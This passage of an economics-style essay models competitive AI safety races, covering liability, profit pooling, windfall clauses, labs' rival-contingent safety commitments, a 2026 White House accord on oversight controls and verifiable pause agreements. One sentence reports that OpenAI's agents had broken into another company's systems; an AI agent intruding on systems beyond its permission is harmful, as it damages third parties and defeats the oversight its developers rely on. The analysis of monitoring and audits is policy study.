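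Liability deals with that harm more directly, and its expected cost to a company falls as AI reviewers improve. Suppose dropping the review adds a 2% chance of a failure that costs hospitals $1 billion. If A had to pay the full amount, its expected cost would rise by $20 million and the tipping weight would be 5.25. But if A could pay only $50 million before going bankrupt, its expected cost would rise by only $1 million and the tipping weight would be 0.5. Compulsory insurance could close most of that gap, provided the insurer charged more to companies without a review.

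### Sharing the payoffs

Suppose A and B put a share φ of their payoffs into a pool and split it equally. A then ends with

(1 − φ)π(A) + φ(π(A) + π(B))/2 = (1 − φ/2)π(A) + (φ/2)π(B)

So A bears 1 − φ/2 of every dollar it loses and φ/2 of every dollar B loses, and the same is true of B. If A cuts, the ratio of A's loss to B's is

λ* = [c(1 − φ/2) + dφ/2] / [d(1 − φ/2) + cφ/2]

Pooling leaves the combined loss at $5 million but moves part of it from B to A. Two companies with weights of 0.4 would have to pool about 29% of their payoffs to keep their reviews. If they pool everything, their payoffs are always equal, so no weight below 1 justifies a cut.

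Pooling profits weakens the incentive to improve. If extra effort by A's managers would earn the company $1 million without affecting B, A keeps only $750,000 of it when the companies pool half their profits. Companies that share profits also have less reason to undercut each other's prices, which is why competition authorities object to such arrangements. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may stop AI labs from pooling resources for safety even when the benefit is clear.

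One reply is to share only exceptional gains. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI firms pledge part of any extremely large profits to good causes and keep their ordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a pledge to the enmity race. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. "Donation enmity", written here as g, is how much worse a firm finds a donated prize than one it wins and keeps, on the scale where 1 is as bad as disaster. The pledge multiplies the enmity between firms by

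(1 − τ)/(1 − τg)

The table applies the paper's formulas to two firms that can see each other's capability. Enmity is 0.5, donation enmity is 0.3, and μ (the range of capabilities) is 2. A prize that a firm wins and keeps is worth 1.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Probability of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
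| All | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

Both firms gain by pledging everything, because the safety is worth more to them than the money. They would refuse if their donation enmity were above 0.42, but this limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous.

The pledge also raises the tipping weight. In the version where no firm knows any capability, with two firms and a μ of 1, full safety holds up to an enmity of 0.5. A pledge of half the prize raises that limit to 0.85. If a firm's own loss when its rival wins is 0.2, the tipping weight rises from 0.5 to 0.74, assuming donation enmity stays at 0.3.

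These effects depend on the firms valuing the causes. If a donated prize is as bad as a disaster to them (g = 1), the factor is 1 and the race is as dangerous as before. Likewise, if A and B each gave half their profit to a cause they cared nothing about, c and d would both halve and the tipping weight would still be 0.25. If each valued a donated dollar at 50 cents, whichever firm gave it, donating would work exactly like pooling.

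The clause can take effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm has to join alone. A leader may still want to stay in once it knows it is ahead. For example, if competition would push the leader's safety down to 0.6, then by the paper's formulas a pledge of 49% restores full safety and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.85.

The harder problem is getting the winner to pay after the race. A firm that has won safely has already benefited from the clause and would only lose money by paying, and the paper acknowledges that such a firm might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The paper argues that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, which is true but doesn't identify one. Placing shares with a trustee before the race might help, if the winner could not overpower the trustee as well.

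### Promises that depend on a rival

Suppose B announces that it will drop its review if A does, and A expects B to notice and respond at once. A can no longer cut alone. Its choice is between two reviews and none, and losing both costs each company $5 million, so the tipping weight is 1. If A puts the chance of a response at q, then

λ* = (c + qd)/(d + qc)

An even chance of a response gives a tipping weight of 0.67, and a one-in-five chance gives 0.43. The formula is the repeated-game limit with q, the chance of a response, in place of the discount factor. It also matches the pooling formula when q is φ/(2 − φ), so a one-in-three chance of a response raises the tipping weight as much as pooling half of all payoffs. B loses nothing by making the threat if it works, but A has to believe it, and B would lose by carrying it out if B's weight were below 0.25.

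Two leading AI developers' safety policies include clauses about rivals, though these cover catastrophic risks, not code review. Anthropic once committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 because, an executive said in a Semafor report, unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

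Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to following the stricter recommendations on its own, but it has adopted "competitor-contingent commitments" that aim to keep it in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

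OpenAI's clause, in the framework it published in April 2025, works in the other direction by allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

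OpenAI was still applying this framework on September 1, 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a new version was on the way and that the company's new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%. An estimate of c for a developer that dropped such monitoring would need to include the compute saved.

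Neither clause is a threat like B's. OpenAI says only that it "may" respond, and its conditions limit how far it would go. Those conditions give a rival less to fear from dropping its safeguards, but without them one careless developer could lower standards everywhere. Anthropic's clause avoids that danger by offering extra restraint as a reward, although Anthropic has to decide which developers are relevant and how to be confident about what they are doing.

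### What conditional statements reveal about λ

What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 fell short of a joint promise to pause. In one session, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination, and Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timelines. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that in a different session Hassabis tentatively supported a universal pause. It also attributes the line "I would prefer that" to Amodei, but the Forum's transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, attributes it to Hassabis.

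In the example, any company with a weight below 1 would rather see both reviews kept than both dropped. So if both men sincerely want everyone to slow down, that rules out only a weight of 1 or more. A company would keep to the bargain after its rivals slowed only if its weight were below the tipping weight, and no company has had to show that. Refusing to slow down unless rivals do too doesn't mean that a company has a positive weight either. When the risk is high, the purely self-interested firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model prefer to stop only if their rival also stops.

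Amodei's own explanation was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that without them, he was very confident he and Hassabis could work something out. That could mean that neither company minds the other's success very much, or only that the two firms could monitor each other more easily than they could monitor China.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later made a similar appeal in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The letter, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows alone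 risks defeat. But a lab that slows alone runs the same risk in an assurance game, so to tell the two apart we would need to know whether a lab would keep racing after its rivals had slowed.

A company's actions are better evidence than its statements, though they can point either way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, on the long history of technology companies saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of its kind while it strengthened safeguards. A company that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to do that unless carrying on would harm it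 more than pausing. That might have been true here, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems. The pause also doesn't give us a value for λ.

### The White House accord

Five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

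*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that it will not slow the race. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that develops more capable AI earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

| What the labs do | Share of compute on capability | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
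|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% by itself | 35% at the other two | Varies by lab | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The top row is a starting assumption of the model. The other rows show that when one lab restrains itself alone, it reduces risk by only 27% as much as a common rule does.

These labs care only about their own payoffs, so setting the relative weight to zero would not stop them from racing. They race mostly to win the prize. Together, the labs would accept another month of delay for a 0.25-point cut in accumulated hazard, but a single racing lab would demand 8.3 points, 7.5 of them because it hopes to win the prize. The accord does not change that hope. Even if audits led every lab to raise the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing harder, and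 the risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under a common rule.

The paper's other remedy, publishing capability findings, resembles pooling everything. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

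The accord may be more useful for decisions about oversight than for decisions about speed, because its audits check the oversight itself. If an auditor's report gave B a 50% chance of learning that A had dropped its review and responding at once, the tipping weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.67. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. When B never sees the report and A faces no penalty, the audit raises the tipping weight only if A's customers or owners react to it.

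### Agreements that the parties can verify

Each lab has a reason to break a shared rule on speed in secret, since a hidden advance still improves its chance of winning. In September 2026, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) therefore asked frontier labs for a pacing framework that third parties could verify. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also favours collective action among labs, with government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier.

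*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much monitoring would be enough if two countries, one six months behind the other, agreed to pause frontier AI while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. At the beginning of the pause, catching up takes 12 months.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds, which leaves the other with 0.6, and 1.0 if the other finds out in time. Monitoring has to meet two conditions:

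- **It has to deter.** A secret advance doesn't pay if its chance of success is at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68%. Monitoring therefore needs only a 32% chance of catching it in time.
- **It has to be affordable.** Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

Both conditions hold as long as the time to respond is at least 6.9 months. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. The time to respond falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two years, and the agreement stops being supportable at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

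Gan's game has no relative weight. If we treat the payoffs as purely absolute and give each country a weight λ on the other's, a secret advance becomes more tempting, because it also hurts the rival. The highest chance of success that still deters it becomes

1.5(1 − λ)/(2.2 + 0.4λ)

The most either country will pay for monitoring stays the same because both pay equally. The table gives the highest weight at which the agreement can hold.

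| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Highest weight at Gan's monitoring cost | Highest weight at half that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 5.7 | None | 0.20 |

Without monitoring, even a country with a weight of zero would break the agreement. Cheap monitoring therefore both extends the pause and allows countries that are more hostile to enter one. Matched safety research, in which both countries commit to the same safety programme and verify it, also helps by making the pause less risky and more valuable. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5, and the highest weight at which it holds at the start rises from 0.22 to 0.29.

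Evasion remains a serious objection. The minimum level of monitoring deters cheating but does not prevent it, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. More monitoring would reduce that figure, but it would use up the gains that make the agreement worth joining. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so a verifiable agreement can still fail if each side expects the other to cheat.

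The problem is worse for close rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too soon for an agreement at Gan's monitoring cost, but not at half that cost. If the two are equally capable, a secret advance puts one of them ahead immediately, and an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. The leading AI companies are probably closer to this case than to the main example.

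### Competitors outside the agreement

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection to any agreement among American companies. Axios quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The objection is weaker for code review than it sounds. Suppose a third company, C, joins the market, and any company that cuts its review costs its two rivals $4 million combined. The tipping weight is then 0.5. A $1 million fine that applies only to A and B raises their tipping weight to 1, while C's stays at 0.5. If C has a weight of 0.6, it drops its review and costs A and B $2 million each. A would still lose by following, because C's decision doesn't change what a cut would cost A or its rivals. A regulator could also fine any company that sells in its market, including C.

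The objection is stronger when an outsider's choice changes what is best for the members. If A and B would keep their reviews only as long as everyone did, C could lead both to drop theirs by cutting its own. In a race for a single prize, a member that keeps its reviews might lose the prize to the outsider.

Even then, a leader may have time to pause alone. In Gan's main example, the leading country can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its AI. If the follower's programme also stays dangerous until it is complete, a pause achieves much less, and even two years of joint restraint leave the risk at 79%.
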